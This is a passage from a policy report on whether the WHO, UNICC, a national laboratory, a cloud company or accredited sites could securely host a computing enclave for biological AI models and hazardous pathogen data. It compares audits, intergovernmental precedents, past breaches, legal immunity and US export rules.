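The staff of an enclave for biological AI would also need experience in running graphics processors for outside researchers, protecting model weights and checking outputs. Most office IT departments lack this experience, and none of the WHO audits described above covers any of these activities.

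That does not prove that WHO has never done them. Auditors examine only some subjects each year, and they could miss a small research team running a few graphics processors. WHO already uses AI to help detect outbreaks, but it could be doing so through an outside service, without holding any model weights. A funder should also ask the International Agency for Research on Cancer, WHO's cancer agency in Lyon, which does its own laboratory research and is more likely than most of WHO to have scientific computing staff.

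A request to WHO should cover the largest set of graphics processors its staff have operated, any model it would have been harmful to lose, and any project in which someone reviewed results before they left a secure system. Good examples would remove much of the doubt about WHO's technical experience. Examples in which a contractor did the work would count for less, though they might show that WHO can supervise one.

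### The best case for WHO

WHO has long handled secrets that matter to governments. Under the International Health Regulations, countries must tell WHO about outbreaks that could become international emergencies. They may also consult WHO in confidence about unclear events, and WHO generally keeps such information from wider release while it assesses the danger. Governments would be more reluctant to report if they expected WHO to publish everything immediately.

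WHO's staff have to judge how sensitive a report is, resist pressure from governments and decide when the public interest requires them to release it. This experience is useful preparation in some ways for hosting an enclave, because the host would face similar decisions at the start of an outbreak.

Running a secure computing enclave is quite a different problem, however. An outbreak report is usually short and loses much of its sensitivity once the outbreak is public, whereas data on how to make a virus spread faster could stay dangerous for decades. Outbreak reports also do not need to be analysed on powerful machines by researchers from outside WHO.

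The smallpox repositories are a stronger precedent, because two rival powers have accepted WHO's involvement with a very dangerous virus. One laboratory in the United States and one in Russia hold the last known official stocks of the virus that causes smallpox. WHO sends teams to inspect the laboratories' safety and security, and a WHO committee of experts reviews proposals for research on the live virus.

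This experience bears directly on how to govern an enclave. The expert committee has to decide whether a proposed experiment is worth the risk, much as an access committee would, and the inspectors have to assess a facility that they do not control. But national institutions own the laboratories, employ the guards and respond to alarms. The inspectors come only occasionally, whereas someone has to monitor an enclave's logs all the time. (A funder should also ask whether WHO's inspectors can still visit the American laboratory now that the United States has left.)

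WHO's openness about its own weaknesses is another point in its favour. An outside assessment in 2023 gave its internal audit function the highest rating available under the profession's standards. The auditor reports every year on overdue work, including work on cybersecurity, and WHO publishes the result. Many possible hosts reveal much less, so WHO could look worse than a rival only because more is known about it. A fair comparison would require every candidate to show its internal audits.

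### Security staff, budget and certificates

In 2023 WHO said it was investing "significantly" in its computing and cybersecurity but gave no amount. It has a cybersecurity team and a security operations centre, and its internal auditor lists a major cyberattack among WHO's ten principal risks. The audit reports do not give the size of the team, its budget or any security certificates it holds.

The audits therefore do not show whether the cuts of 2025 and 2026 reached the people who protect WHO's systems. A stable headcount could also be misleading, because replacing two experienced engineers with two junior contractors would weaken the team without changing its size.

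Besides the list of posts before and after the cuts, a funder should ask for the hours when someone is on duty. The best-known certificate for managing information security is ISO 27001. If WHO has one, its scope matters, because a certificate for one office or data centre does not cover another. The certificate would also not prove that WHO could keep out the attackers an enclave has to plan for.

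### WHO's score on the ten tests

The table shows how WHO rates on each of the ten tests for a host, based on the available evidence. "Met" would mean WHO already does the required work in a comparable system. "Not met" means the auditors found a closely related control incomplete, or WHO cannot yet have done what the test requires. "Unknown" means the evidence does not settle whether WHO meets the test.

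| Test | Score | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Classifies all data and models | Not met | All seven recommendations on data governance were overdue in February 2025 |
| 2. Checks users properly and on time | Not met | Some offices skipped background or reference checks on experts and consultants |
| 3. Keeps users from raw data, the internet and other projects | Unknown | The audits do not cover research computing of this kind |
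| 4. Has enough graphics processors and keeps weights inside | Unknown | The audits do not cover either |
| 5. Can trace every software package | Unknown | Six of seven recommendations on IT suppliers were overdue, but they may not concern software packages |
| 6. Catches dangerous outputs | Unknown | The audits do not cover output checking |
| 7. Notices a theft at night, even by an administrator | Unknown | WHO has a security operations centre, but its hours and test results are not in the audit reports |
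| 8. Cuts off a user within minutes | Unknown | WHO withdraws access when people leave, but does not report how fast |
| 9. Has rehearsed a break-in and an emergency release | Not met | WHO has no enclave whose data it could practise releasing |
| 10. Has outside confirmation of its security level | Not met | WHO has no enclave to assess, and five high-risk recommendations on passwords and administrators' accounts were overdue |

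WHO meets none of the tests on this evidence, but six of the ten scores are unknown rather than failures. Some of the failures may be out of date. If WHO has closed the password and data governance audits since February 2025, the first score should probably change to unknown, and the last score would depend only on an outside assessment.

WHO could answer several of the open questions before it receives any hazardous data. It could invite outside testers to use an ordinary account on one of its existing restricted systems, try to reach files they should not see, and stage a data theft at night. The testers would record how long it took for someone to notice and shut down the account. The test would take weeks, and a funder could offer to pay for it as the first step of any agreement.

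## How other international organisations have protected sensitive data

WHO's slow repairs to its central computing may reflect a weakness of its own, or the difficulties of being an intergovernmental organisation, which recruits from many countries and waits for its members to agree on a budget. Comparing WHO with three other intergovernmental bodies helps to distinguish these explanations, because governments trust those bodies with information that matters to national security. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague inspects chemical sites. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), also in Vienna, monitors the world for nuclear explosions.

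### The nuclear agency's safeguards system

Countries with safeguards agreements declare their nuclear facilities and material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and its inspectors check the declarations. The IAEA therefore knows what nuclear material a country has and where it is. In 2017 its safeguards staff worked in 182 countries and carried out more than 2,000 inspections.

The IAEA long kept these records on a mainframe computer. *The Modernization of Safeguards Information Technology (MOSAIC)* (Abazi and Coyne, 2018) describes the system that replaced it, which gives safeguards staff access from every office under controls that managers can adjust. The project cost €41 million and employed 150 in-house professionals, who wrote more than 20 applications, according to the IAEA (2018). The agency now keeps confidential information in what it calls an "autonomous IT environment",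 separate from its ordinary office computing. Governments can also send information through an encrypted portal, which the IAEA expected a first group to start using by mid-2017.

Work on MOSAIC took longer than the three years, from 2015 to May 2018, that the IAEA gives for the project. In 2015, the IAEA reported that it had completed a first phase on 15 May of that year, on time and within budget, after moving more than 60 million records to the new system. A new host should allow for similar preparation before its own project officially starts.

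The announcement of MOSAIC's completion does not break down the €41 million into compulsory fees and voluntary contributions, or explain how the IAEA vets the people who run the system. The IAEA's statute forbids staff to disclose confidential information, and a country can refuse a particular inspector.

MOSAIC served a single department and used the agency's own developers, which may be why it went better than WHO's late and costly management software. (The praise for MOSAIC comes from the IAEA itself, and an independent audit might be less kind.)

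### The chemical weapons organisation's rules

The Chemical Weapons Convention obliges the OPCW to "take every precaution" to protect what it learns about civil and military sites. The OPCW's confidentiality policy (OPCW, 2017) sets out how staff do this. They mark confidential material as restricted, protected or highly protected, and they or the computer system record who opens it and when. Copying a highly protected document usually requires the consent of a second, senior person, and staff number each copy. Where they can, staff file information about a chemical plant under a code so that readers cannot identify the plant.

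When OPCW staff combine or analyse confidential data, they must classify the result at least as highly as its most sensitive source, and higher if the combination reveals more. This rule would be especially useful in an enclave for biological AI, where it would stop someone from treating a model as harmless just because each dataset behind it looked harmless.

The OPCW has no police or intelligence service to investigate its recruits. The treaty's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* requires staff to meet "the highest standards of efficiency, competence, and integrity". The policy then relies on limiting staff to the information their job requires, and access to highly protected information needs written permission case by case. The OPCW must tell a government at least 30 days before a staff member gets access to confidential information about its territory. The government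 can use that time to object, although the rule requires only notice.

The OPCW can share confidential information with outside experts and laboratories if the Director-General or a delegated senior official approves and each recipient is bound by a secrecy agreement. It has procedures to find the cause of a suspected leak and the damage done, and a separate commission settles disputes over confidentiality. WHO could adopt much of this for an enclave. The 30-day notice would be harder to copy, because an enclave would hold data from many laboratories and could not easily give every government a say over every engineer.

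### Its network and laboratory

In December 2024, the OPCW finished moving to Citadel, a new network on its own premises. The OPCW (2025) describes the move in its annual report for 2024 as on schedule and without disruption, but does not give Citadel's cost or say how long it took to build. Also in 2024, the OPCW introduced a tool to manage and monitor administrators' accounts.

The OPCW also monitors its network continuously for threats. It reported many attacks on its staff in 2024, some of them sophisticated. Governments also made mistakes in handling confidential information, but these incidents fell from 25 to 10 in a year after the OPCW gave officials more training. An enclave would likewise depend on its users' institutions to handle data properly, and would need to budget for training them.

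Until the early 2010s, governments had to have a diplomat deliver their confidential declarations, according to *The Secure Information Exchange (SIX) Project at the OPCW* (2014). SIX lets them send these electronically. The OPCW (2026) reported that 69 of its 193 member states had registered by April 2026, with 137 active users between them. Only 9 per cent of the users, or about 12 people, came from Africa. Some governments may have little to send, but a secure service does not automatically reach every member just because it is open to them all. An enclave meant to give the virologist in Nairobi fair access would need people to help her institute join.

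The OPCW shares some of WHO's weaknesses. Over five years its managers carried out 66.4 per cent of the internal auditor's recommendations. In 2018 the auditor made critical findings about its plans for continuing to operate in a crisis. Six years later, many divisions had written their plans, but the OPCW still needed a person dedicated to this work. Slow follow-up on audits may well be common among intergovernmental bodies. However, the OPCW dealt with administrators' accounts, which matter most for protecting secrets, while WHO let that work fall years behind.

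The OPCW's laboratory was a separate project. Staff examined the options in 2017 and set a budget of €33.5 million, according to the OPCW's *Centre for Chemistry and Technology*. Construction began in June 2021, and the OPCW accepted the finished building in January 2023, more than five years after the first study. The OPCW (2023) put the total at more than €34 million, all in voluntary contributions from 57 countries, the European Union and other donors. The EU and its member states gave €16.2 million, nearly half, according to the EEAS's *Building Resilience Against Future Chemical Weapons Threats* (2023).

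WHO could therefore reasonably hope to raise voluntary money to build an enclave. A building gives donors a visible result, and their commitment ends when construction does. Donors are harder to find for the salaries that follow. The OPCW's members have asked for core activities to move gradually into the regular budget, which is funded almost entirely by members' fees.

### Compulsory fees and leftover money

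The OPCW's budget for 2026 is €82.9 million, of which compulsory fees provide €80.0 million, or 96 per cent, according to its budget decision (OPCW, 2025). At WHO, compulsory fees cover about a quarter of the base budget. The OPCW has 32 member states in arrears, but it collected 94.6 per cent of its fees for 2024.

Even so, the OPCW has paid for much of its extra security from cash surpluses. The OPCW's *Request for the Establishment of a Special Fund for Cybersecurity, Business Continuity* (2018) asked for €777,175 from an old surplus because members were worried about rising fees. They approved the fund that November. Three years later, the OPCW (2021) reported that the balance had fallen to €55,211. By mid-2025 it had risen to €4.1 million, all of which the organisation had committed or was about to commit, and members then added €1.75 million. Most such surpluses arise because members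 pay their fees too late for the OPCW to spend them in the year they were due. Relying on late payments is not a good model for funding an enclave's security.

Disputes over unrelated issues can also affect votes on security funding. The 2019 budget rose by 2.4 per cent, partly to improve cybersecurity and partly to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria, work that Russia and several other states opposed. Members adopted the budget by 99 votes to 27, according to a British government statement on the website Parallel Parliament (2018). The 27 probably objected more to the Syria work than to the cybersecurity spending, but the budget they voted against included both.

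Buildings need protection as well. Demonstrators forced their way into OPCW headquarters in December 2021. Three years later the organisation had rebuilt the entrance lobby but still needed €6 million for gates, a guard house, a fence and alarms to meet the UN's minimum standards. The Netherlands had agreed to pay €1 million of the €3 million needed for the fence and alarms. The work was still incomplete in November 2025. A budget for an enclave that covers only servers and engineers would omit expenses like these.

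### The test-ban data centre

The main security task of the CTBTO's International Data Centre is to show that nobody has altered the readings it receives. These come from more than 300 stations that monitor the ground, the oceans and the air for explosions, or test the air for radioactive particles. All member states can have the data, so the centre has fewer secrets to keep from them than the IAEA or the OPCW. The stations sign their data digitally, and the organisation sends it to Vienna over its own communications network.

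The test-ban treaty organisation's data centre has served member states since 2000, about three years after the organisation started work, but the network of stations is still incomplete. The treaty has never entered into force, but its signatories pay yearly fees anyway. The organisation's budget, roughly $130 million in recent years, covers both the stations and the data centre. WHO's members could therefore pay for a shared technical service without waiting for a treaty to take effect, but they would have to want it as much as the test-ban signatories wanted theirs.

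Outside scientists can also apply to use the test-ban data for research, under an agreement that limits how they use the data. This makes the CTBTO closer to an enclave than the other two bodies, whose systems mainly serve their own staff and governments. But giving earthquake researchers seismic readings is much less risky than giving virologists data on how to make a virus spread.

### Attacks on international organisations

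The table summarises what governments, journalists and the organisations themselves have made public about six attacks.

| Target | What the intruders reached | Time before detection | How the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPCW, 2018 | Nothing, according to the Dutch government | Stopped during the attempt | The Dutch government announced it about six months later |
| UN offices in Geneva and Vienna, 2019 | At least 42 servers | About six weeks | *The New Humanitarian*, a news site, revealed it in January 2020 |
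| International Committee of the Red Cross, 2021–2022 | Records on more than 515,000 people | 70 days | The Red Cross announced it within a day or so of confirming it |
| International Criminal Court, 2023 | Not public | Not public | The court announced it within about a week of detecting it |
| International Civil Aviation Organization, confirmed in 2025 | About 42,000 records from job applications | Not public | The organisation confirmed it after someone claimed online to have released the data |
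| International Criminal Court, 2025 | Not public | Not public | The court announced it within about a week of detecting it |

The attempt to hack the OPCW failed because Dutch military intelligence caught four Russian intelligence officers beside the headquarters and expelled them. Russia denied the accusation. The OPCW's own defences might have stopped the attack, but they were not tested. The OPCW, a small organisation with valuable secrets, depended on its host country's counter-intelligence service. WHO's headquarters is in Switzerland, so a funder should ask the Swiss authorities how they would protect an enclave and whether they would share warnings with its operator.

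The UN handled the 2019 intrusion badly. It told staff to change their passwords but did not tell most of them that intruders had been in the network, and the public heard nothing for months. The UN said this was because it had not been able to establish exactly what the intruders had done. Its legal immunity also protected it from privacy regulators, who can fine companies for failing to disclose a breach. WHO has similar immunity, which would help an enclave by making it harder for governments to seize data through the courts but would also reduce the pressure to disclose a theft. The agreement with each data owner should therefore set a deadline, in hours, for telling them about a suspected break-in.

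The Red Cross, a private organisation with duties under the Geneva Conventions, was much more open about its data breach. The stolen records belonged to a programme that reunites families separated by war and disaster, and were on servers at an outside company in Switzerland. The Red Cross took the systems offline, which hampered the search for missing relatives, and restored them only after outside testers had tried to break in. It also admitted that it had not installed an important security update in time. WHO, too, has been slow to repair known weaknesses.

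The International Criminal Court is the strongest evidence that good institutional design does not always keep intruders out. It has a narrow mission, compulsory fees from its member states and a legal duty to protect witnesses, who could be killed if their names leaked. Intruders still got in during 2023, in what the court called an attempt at espionage, and it reported another sophisticated attack less than two years later. It may have kept its most sensitive files out of reach both times, but it has not published enough for outsiders to judge.

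An earlier incident at the IAEA ended better. In 2012 someone published scientists' contact details taken from an old server that the agency had shut down. Yukiya Amano, then the IAEA's head, said he had no sign that safeguards information had leaked. Like WHO's ageing extranet in 2020, the server shows that an organisation can overlook a system it no longer uses much. The incident also suggests that keeping the safeguards records separate was worthwhile.

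### The Joint Inspection Unit's review

The Joint Inspection Unit, which examines management across the UN system, reviewed cybersecurity in 2021. It recommended that the head of each organisation report to the governing body on how well prepared the organisation was, and that governing bodies give direction and money where they found gaps. It also proposed a fund at UNICC, the UN's shared computing centre, for defences that several organisations could use together.

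The review is five years old, and much of it predates AI systems that can do much of an attacker's work. Since then, WHO has set up a security operations centre, and the OPCW has replaced its network and tightened control of its administrators. These are improvements, but they are not evidence that the UN system as a whole has followed the unit's advice. The unit oversees WHO, so WHO's response to the review should be among the papers of its governing bodies. A funder should compare that response with the internal auditor's list of overdue work.

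### What the better cases have that WHO lacks

Intergovernmental organisations can run protected computer systems. The IAEA and the OPCW both do so, the OPCW with an annual budget of about $100 million. WHO, however, has only some of the conditions that helped them.

Both have a legal duty of confidentiality that covers the data they hold. WHO's duty under the International Health Regulations is narrower, because it concerns outbreak reports from governments rather than hazardous datasets from university laboratories. WHO's members could create a duty in the annex on pathogen sharing they are still negotiating, or in a separate agreement. Drafting it would be fairly inexpensive, but members might take years to agree on it, since they still disagree about whether users of pathogen sequences should give their names.

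Even without the United States, WHO's compulsory yearly fees come to several times the OPCW's whole budget. WHO could use them to pay for a secure network if its members gave it priority. But the fees must also fund hundreds of health programmes, whereas the OPCW could not do its main job without protecting what it learns from inspections.

A narrow mission is therefore the condition WHO most clearly lacks, and money alone cannot provide it. When the IAEA's safeguards system fails, inspectors cannot work and the Director General hears about it that day. An enclave at WHO would serve a few hundred specialists, and a Director-General dealing with an epidemic could easily neglect it for a year without most members noticing.

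WHO could avoid this problem by giving the enclave some independence. Its cancer agency in Lyon has its own participating states, governing council and budget within WHO. Under a similar arrangement, interested countries could fund and supervise the enclave, and its director would have no other job. But this would take years to negotiate, and it could leave out the poorer countries that have the most to gain from an international host, unless richer members paid for their access.

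This evidence comes from only a handful of organisations, and the successful ones may have had breaches that nobody has found. An organisation that monitors its network carefully will also discover more intrusions, so a clean public record can be a sign of poor monitoring. Neither the IAEA nor the OPCW lets outside researchers train AI models on the data in its protected network. Their experience is good evidence that an international body can keep secrets from outsiders, but weaker evidence that it could protect those secrets while letting hundreds of outsiders work with them.

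## Who could operate the enclave on WHO's behalf

WHO could host an enclave without running the machines. There are five realistic arrangements:

- WHO builds the enclave and runs it with its own staff.
- The United Nations International Computing Centre (UNICC), a shared computing provider for UN bodies, runs it for WHO.
- A host state, or one of its national laboratories, runs it under WHO's rules.
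- A commercial cloud company runs it under contract.
- WHO only writes standards, and accredits enclaves that others own and run.

The operator needs security expertise, and WHO needs enough control over the encryption keys and the administrators to stop misuse. The choice of operator also determines how much legal immunity the enclave has, how easily one government could spy on it or shut it down, and whether it would survive another fall in WHO's income.

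### UNICC's ties to WHO

The UN, the UN Development Programme and WHO founded UNICC in 1971. It has no shareholders. Its highest body is a Management Committee, to which each partner organisation usually sends its chief information officer, according to the *IOD GRC Opinion* (2026) by the internal auditors of the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UNICC client. Clients that are not partners can buy existing services but have no vote on new ones.

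UNICC is not really independent of WHO. In 2021 United Nations inspectors described it as legally and administratively attached to WHO, whose rules it uses to hire people, sign contracts and spend money. If UNICC ran the enclave, the engineers would be different, but the enclave's legal standing would be much the same as if WHO ran it. WHO's internal audit office also audits UNICC, so WHO would be checking its own contractor, and the enclave would still need an assessor from outside both bodies.

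UNICC's status may change. A committee of senior UN managers finished a review of the centre in autumn 2025, according to the UN Chief Executives Board's *Report of the High-level Committee on Management at its fiftieth session* (2025). The managers asked UNICC's own committee to deal with the centre's name, its "legal distinctions", its governance and the authority of its director. They also wanted UNICC to put its core shared services before new ventures, and an enclave would be a new venture. If WHO signs an agreement before UNICC settles these matters, the agreement should state which body would be responsible for a breach.

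### How clients pay UNICC

UNICC has no core funding. Each client pays for the services it uses, at rates the Management Committee approves. UN Today's *Digital foundations for the UN family* describes a "strict zero-cross-subsidy policy", under which one client's fees cannot support another client. UNICC's *Biennial Report 2024-2025* (2026) shows that the centre spent $260.1 million in 2024–2025 and that no client provided as much as a fifth of its service revenue.

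UNICC would therefore probably survive a financial crisis at WHO, but the enclave might not, because UNICC could not use other clients' fees to keep it open after its funder stopped paying. UNICC also earns no surplus and has no research budget, so someone else would have to pay to develop the enclave before it had any users.

UNICC's clients are losing revenue. The UN Chief Executives Board's *HLCM 51st Session Final Report* (2026) projects that revenue across the UN system will fall by about 21 per cent between 2024 and 2027. UNICC still expects its budget to grow to about $270 million in 2026–2027, and it signed 814 service agreements in 2025, up from 753 in 2024. Budget cuts may lead agencies to use more shared services, but they could also lead agencies to cancel some of the services they already use.

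WIPO's experience with UNICC shows how a contract would work. Each service has its own agreement, which lists both sides' duties and the estimated cost, and UNICC sends itemised monthly bills. Significant changes to a service's scope or cost require a formal request, so WHO should put urgent duties, such as cutting off a user within minutes, into the original agreement.

### UNICC's security services

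UNICC sells security services that include monitoring, incident response, forensics, digital identity certificates and penetration testing, in which hired experts try to break in. Its operations centre runs day and night, and in 2025 it monitored more than 120,000 user accounts and 100,000 devices. UNICC's biennial report gives two figures for the number of organisations it protects, "70+" in the text and 48 in a chart, perhaps because they count different services.

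UNICC is certified to ISO 27001 for information security and ISO 22301 for keeping services running in a crisis. By November 2025 it had added a privacy certificate. Every year an outside firm also tests its controls under ISAE 3402 for financial reporting and ISAE 3000 for information security. These certificates and tests are good signs of orderly management, but they do not show that UNICC could meet RAND's SL3 or SL4, the security levels an enclave would need. A funder should ask for the full ISAE 3000 report, including any controls that failed.

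In 2021 the inspectors found that clients' opinions of the work ranged from "very satisfied" to "very dissatisfied", with roughly equal numbers of admirers and severe critics. Several critics thought private companies offered better value. The inspectors urged agencies to reconsider each service on its merits, and thought that making the services compulsory might be counterproductive. UNICC's *Cybersecurity solutions* nonetheless presents their review as a recommendation of its services to all UN agencies.

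UNICC has grown considerably since that review. In 2021, only five of the UN bodies the inspectors covered had ever used its shared security operations service, and security brought in 6.1 per cent of its funding. In UNICC's own 2025 survey, 94 per cent of respondents were satisfied with its security services. Dissatisfied clients may have left or not replied, so WHO should also speak to agencies that have stopped using them.

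UNICC can also raise money for security through a fund for shared defences, which the inspectors had proposed and UNICC opened in April 2024. Luxembourg and Spain have since pledged money to it. The fund could perhaps support a monitoring team that also covered the enclave, but it would be poorly suited to paying the enclave's own running costs.

### UNICC's experience with sensitive AI

The UNICC service closest to an enclave is UNIQCloud, a private cloud for highly sensitive data launched in January 2025 (UNICC, 2025). UN personnel manage it, and it runs only in UNICC's own data centres. It uses the open-source platform OpenStack, which would make it easier for WHO to move to another operator later.

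WHO would have to negotiate two features of UNICC's service. UNICC's *The Benefits of Private Cloud Computing Environment* lists "multitenancy", meaning that several clients share the same hardware. This saves money, but an enclave should have its own machines for hazardous work. UNICC also promises UN personnel, but 317 of its 687 people are consultants, so the agreement should define "UN personnel" more closely. It should also limit administrator rights to named people whom WHO has approved.

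UNICC's published AI work carries much less risk than an enclave would. Its AI Hub, which opened in July 2025, offers a "sandbox" where agencies can test AI tools on trusted data. UNICC also led the technical work on UNifyHR, a chatbot that looks up personnel policies from 13 agencies. Neither project shows that UNICC can protect a dangerous model's weights from a determined thief. UNICC was still exploring access to Luxembourg's supercomputers when it published its biennial report in 2026.

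UNICC may have done more sensitive work that it cannot publicise, and a funder should ask whether it has. If not, UNICC could start with a pilot that uses harmless data and planted decoys, so that a failure would cost only money.

### Comparing the five arrangements

If WHO ran the enclave itself, one organisation would set the rules, hold the keys and employ the administrators, so nobody could blame a contractor. But WHO would also have to hire most of the specialists it needs, and its auditors have found it slow to fix weaknesses in passwords and administrators' accounts.

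A national laboratory could bring staff with security clearances, guarded buildings and help from the country's counter-intelligence service, none of which WHO can easily create. The smallpox repositories already work similarly, with national institutions guarding the virus and WHO inspecting them. But the laboratory's staff must obey their own government. Other countries might also suspect the host of studying the data for its own biological defence programme, or for something worse, and a promise not to look would be hard to verify.

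Large cloud companies have more security engineers and graphics processors than any UN body, but they still make serious mistakes. In 2023, Chinese hackers used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of senior American officials, and a US government review board later called the intrusion preventable. A company also has to obey its home government. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities with a suitable court order can demand data that an American provider controls, even if it is stored abroad.

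A government can also interrupt a service. The Associated Press reported that the International Criminal Court's prosecutor lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States imposed sanctions on him in February 2025. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court itself. Using a European cloud company would reduce the risk of interruption by the United States, but the company would have to obey its own government.

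If WHO accredited enclaves without running them, it could use several laboratories rather than depend on one. Researchers might have a site closer to them, and data owners could choose a country they trust. However, each enclave that holds a copy of a hazardous file is another place where it could be stolen, so accredited enclaves should divide the most dangerous material among themselves rather than each keep a copy.

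| Operator | Security skill | Keys and administrators | Legal immunity | Exposure to one government | If WHO's income falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHO | Weak at present | Strong: WHO controls both | Strong | Moderate: mainly Switzerland | Weak: the enclave competes with health programmes |
| UNICC | Fair: monitors day and night, but has no public record with hazardous models | Fair to strong, if WHO holds the keys and approves administrators | Probably strong, but its legal status is under review | Moderate: depends on which country has the data centre | Fair: UNICC survives, but the enclave needs money in advance |
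| Host state or national laboratory | Potentially the strongest | Weak, unless someone else holds the keys | Weak | High | Strong, if the state pays |
| Cloud company | Strong | Fair: WHO can hold the keys, but the company employs the administrators | Weak | High: the company's home government | Weak: service ends when payment does |
| Several accredited enclaves | Varies, so WHO must test it | Weak, unless accreditation includes control of keys | Usually none | Lower overall, high at each site | Strong for the machines, weaker for inspections |

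The ratings are judgements, and a laboratory or company could do much better or worse than its row suggests. A national laboratory looks best for the most hazardous data, provided another body holds the keys, because security skill takes the longest to build. UNICC is a better choice for a pilot, and it could hold the keys to an enclave that another body runs.

The laboratory could store only encrypted data, and each research session would need a short-lived key from a separate service at UNICC, which already sells digital certificates and has staff on duty at night. If WHO objected to something, UNICC would stop issuing keys and the open sessions would expire. The protection would be incomplete because a computer usually has to decrypt data to work on them, so a dishonest administrator could copy them during a session. Confidential computing would reduce that risk once it is practical for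 this kind of research.

### What legal immunity does

WHO's immunity comes mainly from the 1947 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the Specialized Agencies and from its agreements with host countries. National courts cannot hear a case against WHO unless it waives its immunity. Police cannot enter its premises without consent, and governments may not search or seize its property or archives. WHO's officials have immunity only for their official work.

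For an enclave, this would stop a court or ministry from ordering WHO to hand over a dataset, but it would not protect the data from hackers or spies.

The protection also depends on who holds the machines. The convention covers WHO's property "wherever located and by whomsoever held", which should include a WHO server in a company's data centre. But the company itself has no immunity, and a government could put pressure on its staff. The United States never joined the convention. Its courts apply a 1945 law, which the Supreme Court interpreted in 2019 as giving international organisations no more immunity than foreign governments have, so they can face some lawsuits over commercial activity. The president can also withdraw an organisation's immunity under that law, which is a good reason not to put a WHO enclave in the United States.

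Immunity would also make it harder to deal with a leak. Suppose an administrator sells a dataset. The sale would not be official work, but the police might still need WHO to confirm that, let them into the building and release the logs as evidence. Under the convention, the Director-General must waive an official's immunity if it would obstruct justice and waiving it would not harm WHO's interests. He judges whether those conditions apply, and he might hesitate if a trial would embarrass WHO or reveal how the enclave's defences work.

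Outside inspection has the same weakness. No regulator can demand entry, and inspection is of little use if WHO can refuse it when something has gone wrong.

Liability is the hardest problem. UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, and the epidemic killed about 10,000 people. Victims sued in New York, but an American appeals court upheld the UN's immunity in 2016. The UN apologised that year without accepting their legal claims. If a leak from an enclave helped someone cause an outbreak, the victims might face the same obstacle, and they might also struggle to prove where the attacker got the data.

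WHO and the host country can settle much of this in the host agreement, before the enclave opens. WHO could promise to waive immunity for anyone the police reasonably suspect of stealing data, to hand over the relevant logs within days, and to give a named assessor the right to enter at any hour without notice. In return, the host country could promise to vet administrators, guard the site and warn the operator of threats, and accept that it has no right to read the data.

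The convention requires WHO to provide a way of settling disputes over contracts, and UN bodies usually choose arbitration. The host agreement should also let people harmed by a leak use arbitration, even if they are not party to the contract. Winning a case would not guarantee payment, because under the convention even a waiver of immunity does not let a court seize WHO's assets. The enclave should therefore have insurance or a separate claims fund. The parties should openly acknowledge that neither could cover the cost of a pandemic.

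If an operator without immunity, such as a national laboratory or company, runs the enclave, ordinary law covers most of these problems. Police can investigate, regulators can inspect and victims can sue. However, courts could also order the operator to disclose data.

### Models, data and chips from the United States

Many of the leading biological models come from American laboratories, and American companies design most of the chips that run them. Whether the owners of these models and chips could supply an enclave depends on who they are and what they supply. Most of the relevant rules date from 2025 or earlier, and the US government changes them often, so each donor would need up-to-date legal advice.

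Executive Order 14155, which began the withdrawal, applies to federal agencies and pauses support and resources for WHO as well as money. A federal laboratory would therefore probably need an exception before it could supply a model or send an expert to an access committee. The order does not forbid private companies and universities from working with WHO, and the withdrawal did not come with sanctions that could have made such work illegal. A university would still have to check the conditions of its federal grants before spending them on the enclave.

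US export controls on advanced chips depend mainly on the destination and on where the buyer has its headquarters, and are strictest for China and a group of other countries. An operator in Switzerland, Spain or Italy would probably not need a licence for a modest cluster. A rule from January 2025 would have limited large shipments to most countries, including Switzerland, but the Commerce Department said in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

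The same rule would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Training Evo 2, one of the largest biological models, took roughly 2 per cent of that, so the rule would not have covered the models that most concern biosecurity researchers.

Older US export controls matter more. They restrict technology for developing or producing certain dangerous pathogens, and some enclave data could fall under that description. Published information is exempt, and so is most basic research that scientists are free to publish. But a laboratory that agrees to keep its results in an enclave may lose both exemptions, because it has accepted restrictions on sharing them. Its data might then need an export licence, even though anyone could have legally downloaded them if the laboratory had published them.

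Whether a licence is needed can also depend on the user's nationality and location. Sending such data to Switzerland may not need one, because Switzerland belongs to the Australia Group, whose members coordinate their controls on chemical and biological exports. Kenya is not a member, so the virologist in Nairobi could pass all of WHO's checks and still have to wait for an American licence before seeing American data. WHO should ask the Commerce Department for a general ruling on the enclave before promising its members equal access.

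A US Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 blocks many commercial dealings that would give China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela access to large sets of Americans' health and other sensitive data. For human genomes, "large" means data on more than 100 people. The rule excludes pathogen data found within human genetic datasets, so it should not affect most virus sequences. It could still affect studies that link a virus to the genes or medical records of infected patients.

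In the same month, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) barred institutions in those countries from its restricted databases. An enclave with NIH data would have to exclude Chinese and Russian scientists, or at least block their access to those files. Both countries are WHO members and could reasonably object. The enclave could store American data separately with its own list of users, but then WHO would be giving some members less access than others.

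A company can refuse to take part even where the law allows it to. It may fear losing government contracts, consider its model too valuable to lend, or dislike the publicity that would follow a leak. It may agree more readily if it can keep the weights on its own machines and answer queries from users vetted by WHO. That would suit many projects, but not those that need to retrain the model. The owner could also end the service whenever its contract allowed.

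A WHO enclave should therefore buy its chips rather than rent them, because access to rented computing could end in a day. An American supplier could stop providing repairs and software updates, but the purchased machines would keep working while the operator looked for a replacement.

### Accreditation without machines

Critics may object that WHO could not enforce its rules if others owned the machines. A laboratory could promise to follow the rules, receive the data, and then ignore WHO. WHO would find out only at the next inspection, if the laboratory let WHO's inspectors in.

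The usual argument is that WHO could discipline an operator by withdrawing its accreditation, and with it access to new data, users and money. WHO used a similar power in April 2022, when it suspended supplies of Covaxin, an Indian Covid-19 vaccine, through UN agencies after an inspection found manufacturing problems. WHO owned no vaccine factory, but UN agencies bought only vaccines that it had approved. India went on using Covaxin at home, so the suspension mattered only to buyers who relied on WHO's judgement.

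Accreditation of an enclave would have no force unless data owners agreed to deposit hazardous files only in accredited enclaves and funders made this a condition of their grants. If member states agree in the PABS talks on a system for recognising pathogen databases, WHO could build on it.

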